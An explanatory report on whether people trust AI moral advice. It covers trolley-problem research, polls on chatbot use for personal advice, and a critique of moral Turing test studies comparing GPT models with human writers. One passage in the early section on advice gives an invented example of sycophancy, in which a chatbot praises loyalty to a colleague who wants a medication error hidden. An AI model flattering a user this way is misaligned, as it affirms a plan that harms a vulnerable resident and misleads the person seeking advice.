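# Public trust in AI moral advice in high-stakes dilemmas, and whether people prefer deliberative reasoning

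## What counts as trusting a machine's moral advice

An AI moral adviser is an AI system that recommends what a person ought to do. In practice this is usually a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which people consult about family quarrels, duties at work, or whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth. Experiments on how people respond to such advice have had mixed results. In some, people rate moral reasoning written by AI above reasoning written by humans. In others, they say they prefer a human adviser, or they praise the AI and then do what they had already planned to do. One explanation for the favourable ratings is that people like deliberative reasoning, which sets out and weighs considerations step by step, and that chatbots supply plenty of it. This preference may also grow with the stakes, meaning how much harm depends on the choice.

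The conflict is partly a real disagreement about how people behave and partly a result of experimenters using "trust" to mean several different things.

### Advice, decisions and rules

In an invented case, Dana runs the night shift in a small care home. A colleague gives a resident the wrong dose of a sleeping pill. The resident is unharmed, and the colleague begs Dana to leave the mistake out of the log. He is good at his job and would probably lose it if she logged the mistake. Dana types the story into a chatbot and asks what she should do.

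If the chatbot recommends reporting the error and Dana then makes up her own mind, the chatbot has advised her. Delegation means letting an AI system make or carry out the choice, as the care home would if it used software to read the shift notes and decide which errors deserve a report. If the software flags every dose that departs from the prescription because the owners decided long ago that all such errors go in the log, it only enforces their rule and isn't being asked for a moral judgment.

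A person can welcome one of these arrangements and reject another. Bigman and Gray documented in 2018 that people are averse to machines making moral decisions, but this is mainly an aversion to delegating the decision. Philosophers who propose AI moral advisers usually want the human to make the final decision.

The chatbot's reply to Dana consists of a verdict, which is its answer ("report it"), and a justification, which is the reasons it gives. Dana may reject the verdict even if she finds the reasons excellent, or accept it and ignore them. If she accepts the verdict because it came from the chatbot, without weighing the reasons herself, she is deferring. An observer could not tell this from persuasion by her actions, since she files the report either way. Sycophancy, an adviser's tendency to affirm what the user already thinks or plans, is another complication. If Dana had half decided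 to keep quiet and the chatbot told her that loyalty to a colleague is admirable, she might rate the advice highly even though it had not changed what she was inclined to do.

### The trolley, the footbridge and the word "deliberative"

Many experiments on moral judgment use sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would save several others. Philippa Foot introduced the most famous one in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed it over the next two decades. A runaway trolley is heading for five people on a track. In the switch version, a bystander can pull a lever to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the bystander is on a bridge over the track and can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger into its path. Either action would kill one person to save five, yet most people accept pulling the lever and far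 fewer accept the push.

Psychologists call the footbridge case a personal dilemma, because the agent does the harm directly, and the switch case an impersonal one, because the agent does it through a mechanism. People who accept the harm because the total outcome is better give a utilitarian verdict, and people who refuse it give a non-utilitarian one. These labels describe answers and reveal little about the people who give them. Guy Kahane and colleagues found in 2015 that people who favoured sacrificing one to save many were not especially ready to help distant strangers in need, which is what utilitarian philosophers ask of people.

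Joshua Greene's dual-process theory attributes the difference between the two cases to two kinds of thinking. The idea of pushing a man off a bridge triggers a fast emotional reaction, and to approve of the push, people have to override that reaction with slower, effortful reasoning about harms and benefits. Pulling the lever triggers little emotion, so people can easily judge it by the number of lives saved. Greene and colleagues supported this in 2001 with brain scans that showed more activity in regions linked to emotion during personal dilemmas. In 2008 they gave people a distracting mental task to do while judging hard personal dilemmas. As the theory predicts, the distraction slowed utilitarian verdicts and did not change the speed of non-utilitarian ones. However, it did not make utilitarian verdicts less common, which is hard to explain if those verdicts depend on effort.

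Kahane objects to the choice of cases. In the footbridge dilemma, the intuitive response is also the non-utilitarian one, so an experiment built on such dilemmas cannot separate how people think from what they conclude. Other cases reverse the pairing. Kant argued that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Almost everyone's immediate response is that one should lie, which also has the better outcome, and it takes considerable philosophical reasoning to reach Kant's conclusion. When Kahane and colleagues scanned people judging cases of both types in 2012, they found that the brain differences earlier researchers had linked to utilitarian content largely corresponded to whether a verdict was intuitive. In 2014, Greene, Joseph Paxton and Tommaso Bruni disputed whether those cases reverse the pattern.

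Research on AI advice does not need to settle that dispute, as long as it distinguishes "deliberative", which describes how someone reaches a view, from "utilitarian", which describes the view itself. "Five is more than one, so push" is a utilitarian verdict with hardly any deliberation behind it. Someone else could write two pages on consent, the chance that the trolley would not stop, and the wrong of using a man to stop it, and conclude "don't push". To test whether people prefer deliberation, an experimenter therefore has to vary the reasoning and hold the verdict fixed. Even then, participants cannot tell from a text that looks deliberative whether the reasoning produced the verdict or was added afterwards. This is as true of a human columnist's advice as of a chatbot's.

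### Four measures that can disagree

Now suppose four researchers want to know whether Dana trusts the chatbot.

The first researcher asks Dana in advance whether she would rather consult a chatbot or a retired head nurse, and Dana picks the nurse. The second gives her two unsigned answers to her problem, one from each, and Dana marks the chatbot's answer higher. This is a blind comparison, in which people judge answers without knowing who or what wrote them. The third shows her the same two answers with their sources attached, and her mark for the chatbot's answer drops below the nurse's. Instead of asking Dana's opinion of the advisers, the fourth records how strongly she leans towards reporting the error before and after reading the chatbot's advice, or checks the log the next morning and finds the error recorded there.

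Dana's responses are consistent because the four researchers asked her different questions. Her choice in advance and her marks for signed answers both measure stated trust, meaning how trustworthy people say an adviser is or which adviser they say they want. The fourth researcher measured influence, which is how far a person's judgment or choice moves after hearing advice. The blind comparison measured only what Dana thought of the text, since she had no adviser in mind to trust or distrust.

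Her lower mark for the signed answer may be a case of algorithm aversion, which means preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even when the algorithm's is at least as good. Researchers can test whether an algorithm forecasts the weather as well as a person does by comparing both forecasts with the actual weather. Dana's problem has no known correct answer to compare advice with, and a person may have a reason to want moral advice from someone who has worked a night shift.

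Real studies show the same splits. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) used the first measure, asking 55 Colombian psychology and nursing students to choose a guide for each of 30 situations, from finding the year the light bulb was invented to wanting revenge on someone. The options were an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult and a priest. Adults received 35% of the choices and AI 28%, but the students mostly chose AI for factual questions and humans for social and moral ones. The sample is small and young, and the students chose from pictures of advisers without receiving any advice. The nearest evidence on labels comes from research on emotional support. Yin, Jia and Wakslak reported in 2024 that AI can help people feel heard, but that an AI label weakens the effect.

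*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that the chatbot's moral advice influences users' judgments. *Tailored to you* (2026) summarises work by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people say they followed an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. Such self-reports are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because someone who was already planning to change jobs can honestly report following advice to do so. They fall somewhere between a measure of influence and a measure of stated trust.

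The widest gap between measures appears in an experiment by Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants discussed a charitable donation with either ChatGPT or another participant, and the experimenters told them truthfully which. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human adviser, with a Cohen's d of 0.92. Cohen's d expresses the difference between two groups' averages in units of the typical spread of scores within a group:

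$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_1 - \text{mean}_2}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.92 means that about 82% of the people who talked to the chatbot trusted it more than the average person trusted a human adviser. Yet the amounts people gave away did not differ detectably between the two groups, or from those of a third group that got no advice.

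### What "high stakes" can mean

"High stakes", like "trust", can mean different things. It most often refers to the severity of an imagined outcome, so a story in which someone dies has higher stakes than one in which someone misses a party. It can also refer to personal involvement, as when participants imagine doing the harm with their own hands. The switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem put the same number of lives at risk and differ only in how direct the harm is. If people trusted an adviser less in the footbridge version, that would not show whether trust falls as more lives are at risk.

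The remaining sense of "high stakes" is a real cost to the participant. Maier and colleagues entered people in a lottery for £97 and had them decide beforehand how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, on the understanding that the experimenters would carry out the winner's decision. The sum is modest and each participant might not win it, but the money is real, whereas the deaths in an imaginary trolley problem are hypothetical. No common scale ranks these two kinds of stakes, so a claim that trust rises or falls with the stakes means little unless the reader knows which kind the experimenter varied.

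### Who asks, and how many

Most of the available polls cover personal or emotional advice, which only partly overlaps with moral advice. "Should I tell my sister what I saw?" fits both categories, while "How do I get over him?" may be only a personal or emotional question.

In the British polls that come closest to measuring this, about one in five adults use AI for personal advice. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* reports that 18% of 2,189 adults aged 16 to 75 had used AI for advice on personal problems by July 2025, and that 9% had used it as a substitute for a therapist or counsellor. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports on an October 2026 poll of 2,000 British adults for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, in which 21% used chatbots for personal guidance, including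 42% of Generation Z adults. Different firms asked different questions, so the difference between 18% and 21% is poor evidence of growth. Of the people in the later poll who used AI this way, 54% found it more helpful than family and friends, and another 30% found the two equally helpful. That group presumably includes few people who tried it once and disliked it.

Surveys that ask broader questions report higher figures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, including companionship and social interaction; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes a survey of 2,000 UK adults that Florence Enock and Helen Margetts conducted in December 2025. Among regular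 AI users, 31% used it for personal and emotional support, including help with decisions. This was more common among women than men, and among younger users than older ones. Of those surveyed, 38% said they trust AI for advice on personal relationships, compared with 67% for health information.

American estimates differ by a factor of nearly three for much the same reason. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half use chatbots and 10% use them for emotional support or advice. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found a share of 27% among adult internet users in May, but it counted people who use chatbots for amusement, company, or advice on relationships and life choices. Newsday reported that the share was almost 40% among adults under 50, more than twice the share among older adults.

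For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked 695 Americans how often they seek moral advice from a chatbot, on a scale from "never" to "once a day or more". In both of the team's preregistered studies, people who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33. This moderate link accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people, and it remained after adjustment for age, education, income and politics.

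More religiously observant people probably turn to chatbots for moral advice more because they seek such advice more often from everybody. This general habit statistically accounted for 81% of the link in the first study and 66% in the second. A greater willingness to see chatbots as moral authorities accounted for a smaller part. Zheng and colleagues conclude that people use chatbots in addition to their existing advisers, not in place of them. Because the studies measured everything at a single point in time, they cannot show whether religious practice teaches people to seek advice or whether people who like seeking advice are drawn to both religion and chatbots.

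## The moral Turing test that suggested a preference for deliberation

The idea that people prefer deliberative reasoning when much is at stake comes from one experiment. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to moral dilemmas from people and from two early OpenAI language models. Other people then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer and said whether they agreed with it. In dilemmas like the footbridge case, these raters agreed more with the models' answers. Garcia and colleagues wrote that this "may reflect a preference for deliberative reasoning in high-stakes situations". They released a preprint in October 2024 and published the paper in *PLOS One* in August 2026.

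By then a shorter version of the result was circulating. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), a critique of using language models in place of human participants, summarises it as GPT-3.5 writing persuasive moral justifications that participants "often preferred" in emotionally charged scenarios. But in the full data, the advantage was clear for only one of the two models and absent when the AI answers looked more human, and nobody tested whether deliberation had caused it.

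### How the experiment worked

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether people could tell their written replies from a human's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a version for moral judgments in 2000. Garcia and colleagues also measured whether people agreed with the answers, since a person can recognise that an answer came from a machine and still think it is right.

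The researchers used 60 short scenarios from Joshua Greene's brain-scanning studies. Some have no moral content, such as one about whether it is appropriate to wait for a promotion before buying a new computer. The others are impersonal and personal dilemmas, including versions of the switch and footbridge cases. Thirty people answered the scenarios with a yes or no and a written reason. The researchers also put each scenario 30 times to each of two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on a setting that made the answers vary from run to run.

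The team combined the human answers with each model's answers to make two collections of 3,600 texts each. Removing answers without a clear yes or no left 3,542 texts in the text-davinci-002 collection and 3,420 in the text-davinci-003 collection. The team made a third collection by editing text-davinci-002's answers to look human.

A new group of 230 people, nine in ten in the UK and the rest in the US, then rated the answers. Each person saw about 45 answers from one collection, roughly half of them by AI. For each answer, they said whether a human or an AI had written it, whether they agreed with the verdict, and whether they agreed with the justification. They earned a bonus of five cents for each correct guess about the author.

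The raters in Garcia's experiment knew from the beginning that they would see both human and machine answers. The comparison was still blind, but all of them were trying to identify the machine's answers and could earn money by doing so. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, had people rate the quality of moral passages before revealing that a computer had written any of the passages.

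A "preference" for AI here means that raters agreed, on average, with a larger share of the AI answers than of the human ones. No rater chose between two answers to the same dilemma.

### The actual author and the believed author

Raters identified the author correctly 64% of the time in the text-davinci-002 collection and 71% of the time in the text-davinci-003 collection, compared with 50% for guessing. The newer model was, if anything, easier to spot. It tended to repeat the question's wording ("it is not appropriate to...") and use connecting words such as "additionally", while people wrote shorter answers, made more typing errors and said "I" more often.

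Garcia and colleagues then compared agreement, grouping the answers first by who had actually written them and then by who the raters believed had written them. The numbers below are Cohen's d.

| Answers compared | Sorted by actual author | Sorted by believed author |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral scenarios, both models | Human answers ahead, 0.58 | "Human" answers ahead, 0.67 |
| Impersonal dilemmas, both models | No significant difference, 0.19 | "Human" answers ahead, 0.31 |
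| Personal dilemmas, both models | AI answers ahead, 0.49 | "Human" answers ahead, 0.50 |
| Personal dilemmas, text-davinci-002 | AI lead not significant, 0.31 | "Human" answers ahead, 0.84 |
| Personal dilemmas, text-davinci-003 | AI answers ahead, 0.67 | No significant difference, 0.11 |
| Personal dilemmas, text-davinci-002 edited to look human | No significant difference, 0.10 | "Human" answers ahead, 0.40 |

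The pooled result for personal dilemmas looks contradictory at first, because raters agreed more with answers that AI had written and less with answers that they believed AI had written. Both can be true if raters tend to credit the answers they like to humans. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, half of them by AI, and raters who identify the author correctly 70% of the time:

| | Raters think a human wrote it | Raters think AI wrote it | Total agreement |
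|---|---|---|---|
| 50 human answers | Agree with 22 of 35 | Agree with 6 of 15 | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| 50 AI answers | Agree with 12 of 15 | Agree with 21 of 35 | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Total agreement | 34 of 50 (68%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | |

AI wins by ten points down the last column but loses by fourteen along the last row. The 12 AI answers that raters liked and took for human work count for AI in the first comparison and against it in the second.

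Garcia and colleagues describe their result as a paradox of this kind, in which people like the machine's moral writing but deny that the machine wrote it. However, neither model showed both effects at a statistically significant level. In personal dilemmas, raters agreed more with text-davinci-003's answers than with human answers, but they didn't agree significantly less with answers they believed came from an AI. For text-davinci-002, only the penalty for answers believed to be AI-written was significant. The paradox appears when the results for the two models are pooled. It may still be real in a weaker form, because raters correctly identified most of text-davinci-003's answers. Their higher agreement with those answers should therefore have produced higher agreement with answers they labelled "AI", but it didn't.

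It's also unclear what causes the penalty. Garcia and colleagues favour an explanation based on group loyalty, in which people think less of an answer because they see its author as an outsider. But the raters formed their own beliefs about the author, so disliking an answer could have led them to think a machine wrote it. Someone who reads "kill the patient, because five is more than one" may be repelled and then conclude that only a machine would write it.

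To separate these possibilities, an experimenter has to assign the authorship label. *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship* (Proksch, Schühle and colleagues, 2024) did this with texts on moral and technological topics. Participants rated the same texts as lower in quality, and their authors as less competent, when the label named ChatGPT as the author. So a belief about the source can lower people's opinion of a text. However, the drop in quality ratings was not reliably larger for moral topics, and the study can't show how much of the gap in Garcia's data came from such beliefs.

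### Were the raters responding to deliberation?

Garcia and colleagues base their suggestion about deliberation on dual-process theory. If careful reasoning can resolve the conflict that a personal dilemma creates, raters might welcome answers that look carefully reasoned. The researchers offer this as a possibility and note that philosophers and psychologists dispute the theory. They did not vary how deliberative the answers were or ask the raters how well reasoned the answers seemed.

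The premise about conflict is also open to question. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024) pools experiments that tried to change how much people deliberate, for example by hurrying them or giving them a second mental task. In personal dilemmas on which people substantially disagree, the average effect on their verdicts was 0.05 on a scale similar to Cohen's d, which was not distinguishable from zero. People could still admire deliberation in someone else's answer even if it makes little difference to their own.

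Garcia's indirect evidence on the idea is mostly unfavourable. Reasoning that sets out and weighs several considerations takes more words than an immediate reaction, so if raters had been rewarding it, they should have agreed more with longer answers. Garcia and colleagues found no significant link between length and agreement in any of the three collections. Length is a crude measure, though, because an answer can be long and repetitive, as text-davinci-003's often were.

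An analysis of word choice gave similar results. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict, from the words in each answer, who wrote it, who the rater thought wrote it, and whether the rater accepted its justification. They also calculated how much each word contributed to the predictions. Words that signal structured argument, such as "additionally" and "reason", predicted both that AI wrote the text and that raters would attribute it to AI. The words that stood out as predictors of whether raters agreed were about the subject of the dilemma. "Lives", "save" and "deaths" predicted disagreement, while "murder" predicted agreement.

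This is some evidence against the deliberation hypothesis, because counting the lives on each side is the most familiar way to weigh a dilemma. It doesn't refute the hypothesis, since a list of words can't distinguish "this saves five lives" from "saving five lives does not justify this". Words such as "lives" are also common in answers to personal dilemmas, where people approve of the proposed act least often, so they may partly reflect the type of scenario.

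The models' answers weren't especially deliberative either, judging from the two that Garcia and colleagues print. In one scenario, a driver can leave an injured man by the roadside to protect the car's leather seats. Text-davinci-003 answered that human life matters more than material possessions, that helping is a moral duty, and that helping him is worth ruining the interior. The answer is fluent and orderly, but hardly anyone would need help deciding this case. In the other example, text-davinci-002 addressed whether a parent may kill the eldest son to save the rest of the family. It stated that killing is never acceptable and therefore refused. It applied a rule, with very little weighing of one consideration against another.

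The most openly deliberative answers may never have reached the raters, because the team removed texts without a clear verdict, including replies that argued both sides without committing to either. They dropped 58 texts from the first collection and 180 from the second. If the same human answers went into both, most of the extra deletions were probably answers from text-davinci-003. The team had a good practical reason to remove these texts, since raters can't agree with a verdict that an answer doesn't give, but the removal makes the experiment a poor test of how people respond to visible indecision.

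The edited collection comes closest to an experimental test of whether people prefer deliberation. Text-davinci-003 was instructed to rewrite text-davinci-002's justifications in simple language, without abstract concepts, in fewer than 120 characters and with the occasional spelling mistake, while keeping the same ideas. This made the AI answers harder to detect. In personal dilemmas, raters identified the author less than 60% of the time, and they agreed with human and AI answers about equally. Since the verdicts stayed the same and only the reasoning was shortened, this might suggest that the longer reasoning had led raters to agree with the AI.

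Text-davinci-002's lead was not statistically significant before the rewriting, so there was no established advantage to remove. The researchers did not edit the answers of text-davinci-003, which did have a significant lead. Even a clear drop would have been hard to interpret, because the rewriting changed length, spelling, vocabulary and level of abstraction together. Garcia and colleagues think the result probably shows that linguistic quality affects acceptance, but this fits poorly with their other finding that length and typing errors had no detectable effect on agreement.

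The study does not rule out an advantage for text-davinci-002. Its d of 0.31 is in the same direction as text-davinci-003's 0.67, and a rough calculation from the published test statistics suggests that the difference between the two models could be due to chance. The data are compatible with a moderate advantage for both models, or with a large one for text-davinci-003 and almost none for text-davinci-002.

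### An explanation by verdict

Raters may simply have agreed with the models' conclusions more often. Suppose, in an invented example, that they accept 70% of answers that refuse to do the harm and 35% of answers that approve of it, whoever wrote them and however good the reasons are. Human writers refuse in 60% of cases and the model refuses in 90%. If *r* is the share of refusals, average agreement is

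$$r \times 0.70 + (1 - r) \times 0.35$$

For the human answers this comes to 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 56%. For the model's answers it is 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 66.5%. The model leads by 10.5 points, although by construction the raters have no preference for its reasoning, its style or its authorship. The size of the lead is the difference in how often the two refuse, multiplied by the difference in how much raters like the two verdicts:

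$$(0.90 - 0.60) \times (0.70 - 0.35) = 0.105$$

This explanation fits the contrast between the two models. Text-davinci-003, which had the clear advantage in personal dilemmas, was also less utilitarian than people in those dilemmas. Its approval differed much more consistently between personal and impersonal dilemmas (Cohen's d of 12.11) than people's did (0.69), although the comparison somewhat overstates the model's consistency because 30 runs of one program vary less than 30 people do. Text-davinci-002 was more inclined to approve than text-davinci-003, and its advantage was smaller and uncertain.

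Garcia and colleagues found that neither model was more utilitarian than the human participants, contrary to a popular intuition about language models. That intuition would suggest that calculation persuaded the raters. But if verdicts drove the raters' agreement, they were favouring the writer that more often refused to sacrifice anyone.

The scenarios make it plausible that verdicts had a large effect. Kahane and Shackel (2010), in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*, asked five moral philosophers to classify Greene's dilemmas by the considerations on each side. Only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones set better consequences against a duty. In one personal dilemma, an architect considers pushing an unpleasant boss off a building to be rid of him. Approving of this isn't utilitarian in any ordinary sense, and people can reject it without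 deliberating.

In another study that Kahane and Shackel discuss, participants unanimously refused the harm in 8 of 21 personal dilemmas from this battery, except for one person in one case. If raters accept 95% of refusals and 5% of approvals in such a case, they will accept a model's answers 4.5 percentage points more often than people's when the model refuses only five points more often. A few careless or joking human answers could produce that gap. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) complained that researchers kept using this battery long after its faults were known, and the moral Turing test still used it.

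The experiment's measure of agreement makes the two explanations harder to separate. Each answer scored 1 if the rater accepted both the verdict and the justification, 0.5 if the rater accepted only one, and 0 if the rater accepted neither. A rater who rejected the verdict but found it well argued therefore gave the same score as one who accepted the verdict but rejected the reasons. The first response would fit a preference for deliberation in someone who dislikes the verdict, and the second would fit the explanation by verdict.

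The researchers already have the data for a better comparison, because they recorded each answer's verdict and asked about verdict and justification separately. They could take human and AI answers that give the same verdict on the same dilemma and compare how often raters accepted the justification. If raters accepted the justifications for human and AI refusals equally often, the preference for AI reasoning would mostly disappear. If the AI refusals still did better, something in the text would explain the difference, which might be deliberation, clear writing or correct spelling.

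The verdict explanation is also a hypothesis until someone makes that comparison. It has more support than the deliberation hypothesis because it accounts for the difference between the models and for the words that predicted disagreement. But the published paper doesn't break agreement down by verdict, so nobody can say whether verdicts explain all or only part of the AI advantage.

### Personal dilemmas and high stakes

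The claim about high stakes is based on a comparison of personal and impersonal dilemmas, so personal involvement is the measure of stakes. Garcia and colleagues did not vary the number of deaths or the severity of injuries within otherwise identical cases, and the raters could lose only a few cents for a wrong guess about the author.

The two types of dilemma differ in severity, but not in a controlled way. In *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, Horne and Powell (2016) found that all the personal moral dilemmas in Greene's battery involve physical harm, compared with about half of the impersonal ones. The personal dilemmas include smothering a baby and cutting off a man's head, while the impersonal ones include voting for an environmental policy that will harm people. Participants rated the personal dilemmas as more harmful and more graphically described.

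An advantage for AI in personal dilemmas could therefore reflect the directness of the harm, its severity, the gruesome descriptions, or the fact that many of these cases have an obvious answer. Horne and Powell assembled matched pairs of dilemmas that would remove some of this ambiguity. In one pair, a fire threatens a space station, and the only way to save the crew is to trap an astronaut in a module without oxygen. The participant pushes him back inside in the personal version, and presses a switch that seals the door before he reaches it in the impersonal version. Harm ratings did not differ significantly between the personal and impersonal versions, but people approved less of the personal ones, which averaged 2.98 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.75 for the impersonal ones. A moral Turing test with these pairs could show whether directness alone produces an advantage for AI. Testing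 severity would require pairs that differ only in the amount of harm.

### What the authors concede, and how old the models are

Garcia and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They write that the effects of moral outlook, language and detection are hard to separate because they did not classify the answers as utilitarian or non-utilitarian. They point out that the AI advantage in personal dilemmas came from text-davinci-003 and the penalty for suspected AI authorship from text-davinci-002, and that text-davinci-003 leaned further towards non-utilitarian answers. This comes close to conceding that the verdicts explain the results, though they don't say so directly. They also say they did not preregister any of the studies, so they had not publicly committed to an analysis in advance.

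They say less about the other difficulties. Their limitations section does not mention that raters might attribute an answer to AI because they dislike it, that averaging the two agreement questions hides the response that matters most to the deliberation hypothesis, or that personal dilemmas may not be a fair measure of high stakes. They also call the models' justifications persuasive, although the experiment did not record what raters thought about a dilemma before reading an answer to it. In the terms used for Dana's chatbot, the experiment tested what people think of a text and did not measure its influence.

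The experiment used text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which date from 2022, four years before the paper appeared. Garcia and colleagues call their results a snapshot of that generation. The results are now outdated as evidence of what AI can do. For instance, the detection rates don't show whether people could spot a current model's answer. The authors expect the penalty for suspected AI authorship to last longer than their other findings, because they attribute it to human psychology rather than any property of the model, but they say this also needs testing.

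Newer systems can do things the experiment could not have covered. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5 proposed ways out of moral dilemmas, such as compromises between the two sides. Paired comparisons generally favoured their proposals over human ones. GPT-5 did best overall but worse than the other two models on practical feasibility.

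Many current models also have a reasoning mode, which makes deliberation much easier to vary than it was in 2022. An experimenter could show people one answer from a model with the mode on and another with it off, but the two answers might still reach different verdicts. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which compares reasoning and default versions of 14 models on 27 dilemmas, reports that reasoning made the answers more decisive and their justifications more coherent, but could also move the answers further from what most people think. If the verdicts differ, people who reject the reasoning version's answer may be rejecting its verdict, so the experimenter would again have to match the verdicts before learning anything about the reasoning.

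## Blind comparisons with laypeople and an ethics columnist

Unlike Garcia's team, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues didn't tell participants that a machine was involved until the judging was over. For *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, they recruited 299 US adults, representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and kept 286 after attention checks. Everyone compared the same ten pairs of short passages. In each pair, GPT-4, a newer model than either model Garcia's team used, wrote one passage, and an undergraduate in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other.

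The passages explained why an act was or was not wrong. Five of the acts were harmful, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or hitting a pizza boy. The other five, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or eating with one's fingers in a restaurant, only broke a social convention. The student wrote that the robber had hurt an innocent man and taken a hard-working person's money to feed an addiction. GPT-4 wrote that the robber had violated the man's right to safety and personal autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would perpetuate a cycle of addiction and harm.

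The researchers gave the students some advantages. They collected answers from 68 students and had raters pick the best one for each act, but always used GPT-4's first attempt. They also corrected the grammar in both sets of answers. Because GPT-4's answers were much longer than the students', the researchers capped GPT-4's at 600 characters, which reduced their average length to 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students.

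### What people liked in GPT-4's answers

For each pair, participants said which passage or author did better on each of ten qualities, or said they had no preference. The table gives the average number of pairs in which they chose GPT-4 minus the number in which they chose the student. A score of 10 would mean that everyone chose GPT-4 every time.

| Quality | Average lead for GPT-4, out of ten pairs |
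|---|---|
| More intelligent | 2.96 |
| More rational | 2.40 |
| Agree with it more | 2.10 |
| More trustworthy | 1.54 |
| More virtuous | 1.17 |
| Fairer | 1.12 |
| Written by a better person | 1.08 |
| Compassion, emotion, bias | No significant difference |

A lead of about three could mean that a participant chose GPT-4 in six pairs, the student in three and neither in one. The large effect the researchers report for overall quality (r = 0.64) reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4, but the typical lead was only 1.4 pairs out of ten.

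In these ratings, GPT-4's widest leads were for intelligence and rationality, which fits a preference for deliberative reasoning better than anything in Garcia's data does. However, participants never rated how well a passage weighed competing considerations, and GPT-4's passage on the robbery gave reasons for only one side. The researchers also did not match the verdicts within each pair, so some of the agreement may have been with GPT-4's conclusions rather than its reasoning, especially in the convention cases, where reasonable people might differ.

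The advantage was larger for harmful acts than for breaches of convention, with median leads in overall quality of 0.9 and 0.4 out of five pairs. The harmful acts were more severe, but they also gave writers more to discuss, so the difference may not show that preference for AI grows with the stakes. A writer condemning an armed robbery can draw on rights, autonomy and harm, while there is much less to write about a man who eats with his fingers. The harmful acts were also plainly wrong, so none posed a dilemma that required deliberation. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's justifications may have been more impartial and nuanced, but they did not test this.

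After collecting the ratings, the researchers asked participants who had written the passages. Just over half said undergraduates, and only seven suggested a machine. Most participants thought they were comparing two human writers, so the higher marks for trustworthiness don't show that anyone trusted an AI.

The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and participants picked it out about 71% of the time. Their success ranged from 58% for a passage about setting a fire to 82% for one about trying on a shirt in a store. They did slightly better on conventions than on harmful acts. Seven in ten cited word choice as a difference between the human and computer passages, and the same share cited length. The researchers also think participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers because they were better, though participants explained their guesses only after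 learning that a chatbot was involved.

Participants preferred a chatbot's moral reasoning in a blind comparison, but at the end of the survey they rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at an average of only 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### Is it only style?

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply to Aharoni's study, attributes the higher ratings of GPT-4's passages to their style. Aharoni and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They wrote that style and content can be hard to separate because readers use word choice to work out what a passage means, and they proposed repeating the test with passages of equal length or with illustrations instead of text.

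In an earlier experiment, reported in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 answer 50 questions from ten advice columns. About 400 people each read one question with both answers, unlabelled, and most preferred ChatGPT's. Because its answers were about twice as long as the columnists' (281 words to 142), the team ran a second survey in which ChatGPT had to keep to the columnist's length. People still preferred ChatGPT's answers.

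The published test statistics imply that, in the second survey, about 77% of participants found ChatGPT's answer more complete, 75% found it more balanced, 73% found it better overall and 69% found it more empathetic. Completeness and balance are roughly what one would expect from a deliberative answer. But people who like an answer tend to rate it highly on every quality they are asked about, so these figures don't show that participants preferred ChatGPT's answers because they were more balanced. Many of the questions also weren't especially moral. The ten columns included Miss Manners and Ask a Manager, and only five questions came from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' ethical questions.

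Word choice is harder to equalise than length, so Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) measured it instead in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies from the preprint. In one, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other participants. In the other, 900 people rated advice by Appiah or GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, without knowing that any of the advice came from an AI. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language than Appiah did, which the researchers think could explain part of its lead, but not all.

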